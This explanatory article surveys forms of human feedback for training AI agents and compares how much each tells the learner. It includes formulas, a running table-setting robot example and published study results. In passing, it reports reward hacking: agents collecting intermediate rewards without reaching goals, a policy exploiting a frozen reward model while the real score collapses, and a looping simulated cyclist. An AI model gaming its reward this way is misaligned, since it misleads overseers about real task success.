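# Matching Human Feedback to the Task and to the Teacher When Training AI Agents

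## What forms can human feedback take, and why does the choice matter?

An AI agent is a program that acts step by step, such as a robot controller, a video game bot or a chatbot that uses software tools. People train agents with human feedback, which means signals about how the agent should behave. The feedback may be a score, an example, a choice between two attempts, a correction or a sentence. The person who gives it is the teacher (also called the trainer, annotator or labeller), and the agent is the learner.

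Human feedback matters because most tasks come without a score. In reinforcement learning, the standard way to train an agent by trial and error, the learner adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A video game supplies that reward but a kitchen doesn't, and hand-written substitutes often go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes learners that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. *Pack It My Way* (2026), a study of a robot that packs objects to a user's taste, makes the general point that feedback can also convey goals a robot could not infer from the physical scene alone.

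### One wish in five forms

Suppose a household robot is learning to set a table. Its owner wants the glasses well back from the edge because the owner's small daughter grabs things. The robot can't learn this preference just by looking at the table.

The owner could watch the robot set a place at the table and give the result 3 out of 10. This single number is called a scalar reward. It tells the robot that the attempt was poor, but not whether the problem was the glass, the fork or the twenty minutes it took.

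The owner could instead guide the robot's arm through setting one place at the table. This demonstration shows the right position for the glass, but it also includes many details the owner did not care about, such as putting the fork down before the knife.

A comparison asks less of the owner, who watches recordings of two attempts and picks the one with the glasses further in. To give a correction, the owner waits until the robot lowers a glass near the edge and pushes its arm inward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a correction as a special kind of comparison, in which the improved attempt is preferred to the robot's own. The two versions differ in little besides the position of the glass, so there are few possible explanations for the preference. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the timing of a correction matters. The robot has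 both versions if the owner repairs a finished attempt, but if the owner steps in halfway, it has to predict how its own version would have ended.

Finally, the owner could say, "Keep the glasses away from the edge, because my daughter pulls them down." This one sentence covers every glass on every table, and the reason suggests that the robot should treat vases and teapots the same way. For a long time, people mostly couldn't give agents this kind of feedback. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) reported that many systems that took advice still required the teacher to write it in a programming or scripting language. Large language models have since removed most of that obstacle, but the advice can still be vague. Here, the robot has to decide how far "away" is.

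These five examples match the five broad classes of established feedback in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024): quantitative, demonstrative, comparative, corrective and descriptive. The taxonomy draws on 141 papers and also covers unintentional signals, such as a grimace while the robot cleans the wrong surface. It is a good guide to what people have tried, but it rests on a literature survey and expert discussion, so it cannot settle which form works best.

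### What the learner is trying to improve

Almost every study of feedback uses a few terms from reinforcement learning. The situation, or "state", is what the learner faces at one moment, such as a half-laid table or a glass in the gripper. An action is what the learner does next. A trajectory is a full sequence of situations and actions, such as one complete attempt at laying the table. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training means changing that rule.

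A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Since a good move now can cause trouble later, the learner does not simply chase the next reward. It tries to maximise the sum over the trajectory, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. The long-term value of an action is the total that the learner can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average:

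advantage of an action = value of the action − average value under the current policy

Suppose the robot holds a glass and can put it at the edge or further back. Putting it at the edge has an expected total of 4, because the child may knock it over during dinner, and putting it further back has an expected total of 8. A robot that picks each spot half the time averages 6, so putting the glass at the back has an advantage of +2. Once the robot has improved and picks the back nine times in ten, it averages 7.6, and the same action has an advantage of only +0.4, even though its expected total is still 8.

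When a person presses a "good" button, they could mean that the robot's last step was good in itself (reward), that it will turn out well in the long run (value), or that it was better than the robot's usual effort (advantage). According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the TAMER algorithm interprets the signal as value, while the later COACH interprets it as advantage. The wrong interpretation can distort what the robot learns. For example, if the owner praises good placement less because it has become routine, an algorithm that treats praise as reward will learn that good placement has become worse.

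### Learning the behaviour or learning the goal

A learner can turn feedback into behaviour directly. The simplest method copies demonstrations by training a policy to predict what the teacher would do in each situation. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced, learns from praise and criticism. It learns to predict the signal the teacher would give for each available action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not plan ahead, on the theory that an attentive teacher has already thought about the consequences.

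The alternative is to first learn a reward model, a function that predicts how good a behaviour is, and then train the policy against it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". The owner judges some of the robot's attempts, the reward model learns to reproduce those judgements, and the robot practises with many more attempts that only the model scores. Then the owner judges a new batch and the cycle repeats.

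Most forms of feedback can feed the same kind of model. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), ratings become target numbers for the model to match, while comparisons and corrections become pairs in which one behaviour should score higher. Even demonstrations become pairs, with the demonstrated behaviour set against random behaviour. (The mathematics behind this treats every form as a choice among options.)

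With a reward model, the owner doesn't have to comment on every movement. This matters because deep reinforcement learning can take weeks of playing time to master a single Atari game, which is longer than any teacher will watch. The learner, rather than the owner, works out which early movement caused a late spill. A developer can also check the reward model on its own to see whether a bad result comes from the wrong goal or from pursuing the right goal badly.

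The policy may learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Collecting new feedback during training helps because the teacher can penalize each exploit as it appears. Direct methods have meanwhile come back into use, mainly for language models.

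### Two meanings of "shaping"

The word "shaping" often causes confusion, so Knox and Stone address it in a footnote. One sense comes from animal training and the psychologist B. F. Skinner, where the trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of the target behaviour. Our owner might at first praise the robot for getting a glass onto the table without breaking it, and later only for placing it well back from the edge. In this kind of shaping, the learner has only the teacher's praise and criticism to learn from.

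In the other sense, common in reinforcement learning, a reward function already exists and someone adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a finished table, and a designer adds 1 point each time it moves a glass away from the edge. The robot can now keep collecting points by sliding one glass back and forth, without ever finishing the table. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into a similar problem in 1998, when an extra reward led a simulated cyclist to ride in loops instead of heading for its destination.

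Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed when such additions are harmless. Their method assigns every situation a number, called a potential, and makes the added reward equal to the change in that number. If the potential is the glass's distance from the edge in centimetres, moving it ten centimetres inward adds 10 and moving it back subtracts 10, so the round trip adds nothing. If the potential returns to zero at the end of every attempt, the added rewards sum to the same total whatever the robot does in between, and the best policy stays the best. (When later rewards count less, the formula discounts the new potential in the same way.) They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest.

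Human teachers do not check whether their praise meets this theorem's conditions. Leike and colleagues observe that people are generally poor at giving scalar rewards directly, partly because they reward progress and adjust to the learner's current policy. If the algorithm treats each "good" as reward to accumulate, a person shaping in Skinner's sense can therefore recreate the cyclist's loop by accident.

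### Two open questions

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was an open research question which form of feedback suits which task. They also described a longer-term aim of building algorithms that can discover how a particular person gives feedback and allow for it.

In 2011, Knox, Taylor and Stone wrote in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* that there were "few, if any, guidelines" on when one way of teaching is more appropriate than another. In their pilot study with students, demonstration worked better than praise and criticism, though how much better seemed to depend heavily on the set-up. The literature has grown enormously since, but Kaufmann and colleagues still write that the best form of feedback is not always clear. It may depend on the task, the user and the agent, and it may change as the agent learns.

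The second question is circular, because an algorithm's evidence about how a teacher uses feedback is itself feedback that the algorithm cannot yet interpret. If a robot puts down a glass and its owner says nothing, the owner may approve, may not care, or may have left the room. Knox and Stone had their 2009 algorithm ignore silence, because the teacher might have stopped paying attention. Two years later, the instructions for the student pilot defined silence as meaning that the agent's recent behaviour was neutral. In both cases, the designers fixed the meaning of silence in advance for every teacher. Leike and colleagues suggest starting with well-established forms of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using them to learn to interpret the rest, but they proposed this as a direction for research and did not test it.

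### What can make one form better than another

A form of feedback that does better on one measure, such as how much information it carries, often does worse on another. The answer to "which of these two?" carries at most one bit of information. If the owner's preferred recording also showed blue napkins, the robot cannot tell whether the owner chose it for the glasses or the napkins. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) contrasts comparisons, which are easy to give but carry little information, with language, which is rich but ambiguous. It addresses this by asking the teacher to give a reason with each choice.

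More informative feedback generally takes the teacher more effort to give. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites earlier work on how slow and difficult full demonstrations can be, and favours ratings because they carry more information than a choice between two options. Forms of feedback are probably best compared by how much they tell the learner per minute of the teacher's time, which varies with the task. For example, a teacher who must read a long text before judging any answer to it may as well rank several answers. Many studies can't measure the teacher's effort because they replace the person with a program that answers from a known reward function and never gets tired or bored. Their results are therefore useful for judging how much information a form of feedback carries, but provide very little evidence of how much effort it takes to give.

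The choice of feedback also depends on the teacher's skill. Few people could steer a many-jointed robot arm well enough to lay a table, but almost anyone can judge the result. Knox and Stone give the example of piloting a simulated helicopter, which only an expert could demonstrate. Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. Knox and colleagues also expected judging to need less expertise, but after their pilot study they suspected that teachers should first be able to do the task or see someone do it competently. The teacher's skill also limits the results of imitation, since a learner that copies a mediocre demonstrator will struggle to do better.

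Forms of feedback also differ in how robust they are to teachers' errors. Some errors are random and average out with more data, but systematic ones, such as praising more than criticising, remain. Ratings look fragile because a teacher's scale can drift, so behaviour rated 7 on Monday may be rated 5 on Friday. A comparison includes its own reference point. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons and rankings to be the most consistent forms. They expect demonstrations given without any reference to vary a good deal, since there are many acceptable ways to do a task such as laying a table. These expectations come from reasoning about the forms, and measurements of real teachers could overturn them.

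Safety during training depends largely on who is in control while the learner is still bad at the task. A simulation can be restarted after a disaster, but a real robot can break itself or hurt someone. When an owner teaches through praise and criticism, the untrained robot handles the glasses itself, and the owner criticizes it after it breaks one. During a demonstration the owner is in control, so Knox and colleagues expected demonstrations to make the first few sessions less harmful. With corrections, the robot acts while a person stays ready to intervene. Human control doesn't guarantee safety, however. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people recorded 168 demonstrations for a robot arm by guiding it by hand, using a joystick or gesturing. The researchers judged about 4% of them, roughly seven, to be unsafe because they could have damaged the robot or the board it was working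 on.

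## How much does each form of feedback tell the learner?

A score, a demonstration and a push on the robot's arm are such different kinds of evidence that it is hard to say which gives the learner more information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts them on a common scale by treating each one as a choice. The owner of the table-setting robot chose one of several possible actions, and the learner works out what the owner must want for that choice to make sense.

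### Feedback as a choice

The model starts with the options open to the teacher. In a comparison, these are the two recordings on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the ways the owner could have moved the arm, although nobody ever lists them. A grounding function then translates each option into a trajectory, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press. Finally, a formula gives the chance that the teacher picks each option:

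probability of an option = exp(β × reward of its trajectory) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the teacher picks the option with the higher reward. Suppose one recording has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. The owner picks the better one with probability 0.5 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. Only the product of β and reward enters the formula, so choices alone can't distinguish a careful teacher with mild preferences from a careless teacher with strong ones.

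Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula by imagining a teacher who settles for "good enough" and whose choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The exponential formula gives the most random of them, so it assumes nothing else about the teacher. In the example, the average shortfall is 0.27 when β = 1 and less than 0.01 when β = 5.

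The learner uses the formula and Bayes' rule to infer what the owner cares about from the owner's choice. Suppose it starts out believing that the owner is equally likely to care only about the glasses or only about the forks. The recordings score 2 and 1 if the glasses matter, and they tie if the forks do. When the owner picks the recording with the better glasses, the learner's belief in "glasses" rises from 50% to 59% at β = 1, and to 67% at β = 5. Even a near-perfect teacher raises that belief only to 67%, because an owner who cared about forks would have picked the same recording half the time.

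### The main forms as special cases

With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

A comparison depends only on the difference in reward between two attempts, so the learner can't tell from one comparison whether both were excellent or both dreadful. Other forms of feedback differ in the options they give the teacher and in what those options represent.

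| Form | What the teacher could have done | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either recording | The recording itself |
| Demonstration | Perform the task in any possible way | The performance itself |
| Correction | Push the arm in any direction, by any amount | The robot's planned movement, bent to pass through the new position |
| Emergency stop | Press the button or leave it alone | Freezing on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
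| Instruction | Say any sentence the robot can interpret | Any trajectory that fits the sentence, all equally likely |

For a demonstration, the sum in the formula runs over every possible trajectory. There are usually far too many to add up, so researchers approximate the sum. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead treat a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, each judged by its long-term value. They do this because a person can't choose a whole trajectory in advance if the world is partly random.

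A correction needs a more elaborate grounding. The owner pushes the robot's arm at one moment, and the algorithm spreads that push smoothly over the rest of the movement while keeping the start and end points fixed. An emergency stop tells the learner more than it first appears to, because the owner could have done nothing. Pressing the button therefore means that the owner prefers the robot freezing on the spot to whatever it was about to do.

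The same reasoning keeps a robot from reading instructions too literally. A robot told to "Keep the glasses away from the edge" could obey by leaving every glass in the cupboard. But an owner who wanted an empty table would probably have asked for one more simply, so the robot can infer that the glasses belong on the table.

### Ratings and silence fit less easily

An owner who rates an attempt 3 out of 10 could have chosen another number, but no trajectory obviously corresponds to a 4. Jeon and colleagues face the same problem with praise and criticism. They take praise to represent what the robot did and criticism what the owner had expected it to do, but the learner may never see that expected behavior.

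*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate formula for ratings. The teacher perceives each attempt's hidden reward with some noise, and cutpoints divide the reward scale into bands, one per rating. If the ratings are "poor", "fair" and "good", with cutpoints at 0 and 2, an attempt with reward 1 gets "good" 27% of the time. If a more generous teacher puts the upper cutpoint at 1, the same attempt gets "good" 50% of the time. The learner therefore has to work out the teacher's cutpoints, which may be unevenly spaced, as well as the reward.

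Real raters seem to differ in this way. In the eight-person study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants used different numbers of rating levels, and they often gave different ratings to attempts that earned about the same reward from the environment, which a simulated teacher would have rated alike. Training on the human ratings still worked only slightly worse than training on simulated ones.

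Silence is hard to model because the basic formula has no term for an absent teacher. Suppose a robot can carry on with its plan or freeze, the two options differ in reward by 1, and β = 1. An owner who is watching stays silent 73% of the time if the plan is better and 27% of the time if freezing is better, so silence is 2.7 times as likely when the plan is better. If the owner is out of the room half the time, those figures become 87% and 63%, and the ratio falls to 1.4.

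Baur and colleagues handle stops by giving the simulated teacher limited patience. The chance of a stop at each step rises with the mistakes accumulated so far, and recent mistakes can count for more. If a recording ends without a stop, the algorithm infers only that the teacher's patience lasted at least that long. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) makes the related point that a correction's timing is informative, as well as the change itself.

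A person's choice of which form of feedback to give can also be evidence. An owner who could have nudged the arm but hit the stop button presumably thought that no nudge would be good enough. Jeon and colleagues simulated this on a grid where every available correction led through lava. A learner that accounted for the unused corrections inferred more strongly that lava was bad than one that used only the stop.

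### Counting bits

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A comparison carries at most 1 bit. A demonstration picked from eight equally likely trajectories carries up to 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of eight. Real tasks allow far more than eight trajectories, so in theory a demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison.

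The teacher's errors remove much of this information. If the learner knows that one of two recordings is better by 1 but not which, the owner's answer carries 0.94 bits at β = 5 and only 0.16 bits at β = 1. Now suppose that one of eight trajectories has a reward of 2, the other seven have a reward of 1, and the learner has no idea which is best. A demonstration carries 2.6 bits at β = 5 but just 0.12 bits at β = 1. The demonstration loses a larger share of its information because the teacher can choose any of seven wrong trajectories, and at β = 1 performs the best trajectory only 28% of the time.

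In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that when all forms of feedback had the same β, demonstrations carried the most information from a reliable teacher, but comparisons carried more from an unreliable one. They explain that a teacher who demonstrates almost at random will often produce a trajectory that reveals nothing about the reward. With a comparison, the learner chooses the two options and can leave out useless ones. In practice, β may also be lower for demonstrations because they are often harder to give. An algorithm can estimate β separately for each form.

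### What a few answers rule out

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, by Larian, Lin and colleagues, measures the feasible reward region, the set of all reward functions that agree with every piece of feedback so far. Unlike a bit count, this region shows which facts about the reward the learner has picked up. A smaller region leaves the learner less to guess.

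They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. Suppose the owner cares about two, the distance of the glasses from the edge of the table and the time the robot takes. The owner prefers a table finished in 6 minutes with the glasses 10 cm from the edge to one finished in 4 minutes with the glasses 2 cm from the edge. Eight centimetres must then be worth at least 2 minutes, so a centimetre is worth at least 15 seconds. The owner also prefers 12 cm in 5 minutes to 14 cm in 9 minutes, so a centimetre is worth at most 2 minutes. Each answer rules out some weightings, and those between 15 seconds and 2 minutes per centimetre remain possible.

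Larian and colleagues gave a learner in a small grid world five pieces of feedback, one form at a time, from a simulated teacher who never makes mistakes. Demonstrations left the smallest region, comparisons the next smallest, then corrections, then emergency stops. Demonstrations did better than comparisons because a comparison yields a single slice, while a demonstration yields one at each step for every action the teacher could have taken but didn't. In a grid with four possible moves, a six-step demonstration can give up to 18 slices, though many of them overlap. The same order held at every budget they tried, from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, although comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20.

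The ranking could well differ if it were measured per minute of the teacher's time. If an owner can answer ten comparisons in the time it takes to guide the arm through one table, a fair test would set five demonstrations against fifty comparisons.

Baur and colleagues mapped what each form of feedback reveals on a ten-by-ten grid, also with simulated feedback. Two demonstrations established the reward along the expert's path but left large areas unknown. The 256 comparisons covered more ground but sometimes overvalued squares that many attempts happened to pass through. Ratings reliably located the goal but revealed little about its surroundings. Stops marked the dangerous areas and gave little guidance on where to go instead.

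### Why unlimited data reverses the order

Larian and colleagues also considered a teacher who gives unlimited feedback of a single form. In the same grid world, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. They proved that unlimited comparisons beat each of the other three forms unless that form already implies the ranking of every pair of trajectories. The order among the other three comes from the grid world example and has no general proof.

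Demonstrations end up telling the learner less than comparisons do because they show only the best behaviour. The owner could lay a perfect table a thousand times, and the robot still wouldn't know whether a late dinner is worse than a broken glass. Comparisons can rank any two attempts, including two bad ones. A correction compares two attempts that begin in the same situation, and a stop compares a trajectory only with a version in which the robot freezes partway through.

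Whether the extra knowledge is useful depends on the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that some reward functions produce exactly the same data from a given source of feedback, so no amount of that feedback can tell them apart. This does no harm if the reward functions also lead to the same behaviour. For example, a robot that can always lay a perfect table doesn't need to rank failures, but it does need to if a guest is at the door and it must choose between finishing late and rushing.

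### Why one environment is not enough

Some ambiguity remains however much feedback the teacher gives, because the teacher can only give feedback on what can happen in the environment. If the owner's kitchen contains only tumblers, no rating, comparison or demonstration there will show how the owner feels about wine glasses.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider every way two possible trajectories in an environment can differ in their features. If a second environment allows a new kind of difference, some wrong reward function always fits all possible feedback from the first environment but contradicts some from the second. The proof constructs such a function by changing the true reward's weights only in a direction that feedback from the first environment can't reveal. In 200 randomly generated small grids, the size of the feasible region varied greatly with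 the layout alone.

Their remedy, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), plans a course of lessons. First, it lists every distinct constraint on the reward that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It then picks the environment that covers the most constraints and keeps adding the one that covers the most remaining constraints until none are left. Finally, it picks pieces of feedback from those environments in the same greedy way, and the learner fits a reward function to that feedback.

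The researchers tested HSCOT on two sets of 50 simulated grids, holding out ten grids in each set for testing. With every form of feedback, the learned rewards led to perfect behaviour on the held-out plain grids and close to perfect behaviour on those containing lava. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random did worse in every case. HSCOT also needed slightly fewer environments. For demonstrations on the plain grids, for example, it needed an average of 4.3 instead of 5.2.

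With random queries on the lava grids, emergency stops outperformed comparisons, even though they rank last in theory. The simulated teacher tended to press the button just before the robot entered lava, which was what the learner needed to know about, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava. The choice of queries can therefore matter more than the form of feedback. HSCOT has a large advantage here that a real robot would lack, because the teacher who plans the lessons already knows the true reward.

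### Scores or comparisons?

Comparisons from people can be better feedback than scores, even though scoring two attempts also ranks them. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed that this happens because people don't compare two things by first scoring each one.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports results from seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers. About half of them gave numbers, and the rest chose the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The table shows the paper's revised figures.

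| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
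| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "errors" in those tasks means disagreement between workers. Comparing was more accurate in six of the seven tasks and faster in all of them. But the comparison version showed the same items in pairs, so workers probably gave about half as many answers, and the time per answer may have been about the same.

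A more accurate answer can still be less useful if it carries only one bit. To weigh the two effects, Shah and colleagues modelled a score as the true quality plus random noise, and a comparison as the sign of the difference in quality plus noise of a different size. They then worked out the smallest error that any method of estimation could guarantee in the worst case. For scores, the average squared error per item is

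(variance of the scoring noise) × (number of items) ÷ (number of answers)

Given enough data, the error from comparisons changes with the number of items and answers in the same way as the error from scores. Collecting more answers therefore doesn't change which method is more accurate. That depends on how noisy comparisons are relative to scores and how widely the items vary in quality.

The theory doesn't give an exact break-even point. Even in the most favourable case, the 2014 bounds guarantee that comparisons do better only if their noise variance is at least 80 times smaller than that of scores. In the experiments, when the researchers pooled answers from five workers at a time, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.17 against 0.33). The two methods were nearly level for spelling mistakes, where the error rates had also been close. The researchers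 advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

Most rating scales are coarse, so two attempts that both get a 7 look identical. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that even without noise, producing a fine-grained ranking takes more ratings than comparisons.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that choices between pairs of chatbot answers can't reliably identify the best model. Such choices don't show whether fixing a factual error in one conversation matters more than improving the style of another. Larian and colleagues' result for unlimited comparisons is consistent with this because it assumes the teacher can compare attempts that began in different situations. Comparing two answers to the same question is more like their definition of a correction.

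Ratings and comparisons can also work together. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality, and let the algorithm learn how good that item is. On synthetic data with a fixed budget, a mix of ratings and comparisons worked better than either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the algorithm concentrated its comparisons on those items.

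### What the analysis assumes about people

Reward-rational choice assumes that the owner has one stable reward function in mind and that each answer is independent evidence about it. If the owner answers ten questions while distracted by the same phone call, the learner still treats the answers as ten independent pieces of evidence. The formula also treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones. This assumption is reasonable for slips of attention, but an owner who misunderstands what the robot is doing can make the same serious mistake every time.

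The learner must also know which options the teacher had. Suppose the owner guides the arm to put a glass 20 cm from the edge because the arm can't reach any further. A learner that thinks 30 cm was possible will conclude that the owner prefers 20 cm. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any form of feedback whose options are implicit, including demonstrations and corrections.

Larian and colleagues make the strongest assumption, that the teacher has infinite β and never errs. One wrong answer can then permanently rule out the true reward. Suppose a centimetre is worth one minute to the owner, but the owner presses the wrong button on the second comparison in the example above. The learner concludes that a centimetre is worth at least two minutes. With a finite β, the same mistake would only make the true reward look less likely, and later answers could make it look likely again.

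## Which forms work best in games and simulated control tasks?

A form of feedback can be informative and still produce a poor agent, so researchers also compare forms by training agents with them. Games and simulated control tasks are convenient for this because they already have a score. Researchers train the agent on feedback alone, without showing it the score, and then use the score to measure how well it performs. They can also replace the human teacher with a program that bases its feedback on the score, as the largest comparisons do.

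### Steering the agent or judging it

In the 2011 pilot study by Knox and colleagues, 16 undergraduates from a first computer science course taught an agent two simple tasks. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a hilltop. Each student taught each task both by steering with the keyboard and by pressing one key to reward the agent and another to punish it, in an order set by a simulated coin toss. The agent learned from the rewards and punishments with TAMER and from the steering by imitation. Both learning methods generalised from the most similar situations in their data, so a difference in results probably came from the type of feedback.

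The researchers expected demonstration to do better in general, because the teacher supplies the right action and doesn't just comment on the one the agent happened to choose. They also expected it to suit tasks where early failures are costly and tasks with controls that feel like a video game. They thought praise and criticism would have the advantage in other situations:

- The agent has too many moving parts to steer, or teachers need one interface for many tasks.
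- The teacher can tell good results from bad ones but doesn't know the best action.
- The teacher has little attention to spare, since judging is probably less demanding than steering.
- The teacher needs to see the agent's current weak spots, which are visible when it acts for itself but not when someone else steers it.

Demonstration worked better than praise and criticism in both tasks, during teaching and when the trained agents ran on their own. But the gap almost disappeared in a comparison of only the form each student used second. This result is shaky because few students used praise and criticism second. The coin toss put praise and criticism first for 14 of the 16 students in Cart Pole and for 9 of the 13 who finished Mountain Car, which left only two students in Cart Pole and four in Mountain Car.

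The instructions seemed to matter too. After 11 students had finished, the researchers told the remaining five to give feedback frequently. Agents trained by praise and criticism then did better in both tasks, but so did agents trained by demonstration, even though the new advice didn't apply to them. The last five students may therefore have been better teachers. In an earlier Mountain Car study, where the researchers prepared people more thoroughly and announced high scores to encourage competition, agents trained by praise and criticism performed much closer to those trained by demonstration.

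The results partly supported the idea about weak spots. In Mountain Car, agents trained by demonstration did much worse alone than the students had while steering, and the students had no way to notice. Agents trained by praise and criticism did about as well alone as during teaching. In Cart Pole, the gap between performance during teaching and performance alone was similar in size for both forms, but the agents trained by praise and criticism did better alone.

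A later experiment suggests that judging an agent in real time is hard partly because people judge actions less accurately than they recommend them. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) gave 20 students about half a second per step to advise a Mountain Car agent. Ten judged its last action, and the other ten told it whether to accelerate left or right next, which amounts to demonstrating one step at a time. All 20 had heard the best strategy beforehand. The recommendations were correct almost twice as often as the judgements.

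Bignold and colleagues suspect that slow reactions explain the difference. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same from one moment to the next, so a late "go right" is normally still good advice. But an untrained agent chooses almost at random, so a late "wrong" can easily be applied to a correct action. They did not test this explanation by slowing the task down. If they are correct, much of the advantage of steering in these studies comes from the speed of the task and should shrink when the teacher can pause.

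### Behaviour that people can recognise but not perform

Both of those experiments used tasks that students could do themselves, but a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot is far easier to recognise than to perform.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used 900 comparisons between clips one to two seconds long to train a simulated robot to do backflips. A member of their team made the comparisons in less than an hour. Meanwhile, the agent got about 70 simulated hours of practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

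Before the backflip, the researchers tested the same method on tasks with a known score to see how much worse an agent performs when it learns only from comparisons. In eight simulated control tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Contractors made most of these comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Depending on the task, their comparisons ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as those from a program that used the true reward.

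Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, people's answers were about as useful as the program's or slightly less so. In the racing game Enduro, though, people's answers trained a better agent than the real score did. Contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, while an agent trained on the score had to overtake cars by luck before it could learn anything. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

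Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores, using a program that supplied the exact total reward of each clip. An exact score carries more information than a choice between two clips, but comparisons worked much better in the control tasks, probably because rewards there vary enormously in size, which makes exact scores hard for a reward model to fit. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to roughly its sign, neither form was consistently better. Inconsistent feedback can't explain these results because the teacher was a program. With human teachers, the researchers also found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

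### Demonstrations when good behaviour is hard to find

A teacher can only compare behaviour that the agent has already produced. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders and avoid an enemy to reach a key before scoring any points. An agent that starts with random moves almost never reaches it. Both clips in every pair then show aimless wandering, so choosing between them teaches the agent very little. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a hard exploration problem.

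Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined two forms of feedback, demonstrations and comparisons. An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then improved through comparisons of its own play. In most runs, a program made these comparisons using the game score.

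The table shows six of the nine games, with 6,800 simulated comparisons in each. For the last column, the researchers also generated comparisons automatically by marking clips of the expert as better than clips of the early agent.

| Game | Expert's average score | Agent, comparisons only | Agent, comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
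| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations made the biggest difference where exploration was hardest. In Enduro they held the agent back, because it imitated an expert who played worse than it could learn to play alone. Comparisons are still needed, as in Pong, where the expert lost on average. An agent that only copied the expert would have lost too, but the agent trained with comparisons won almost every point. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

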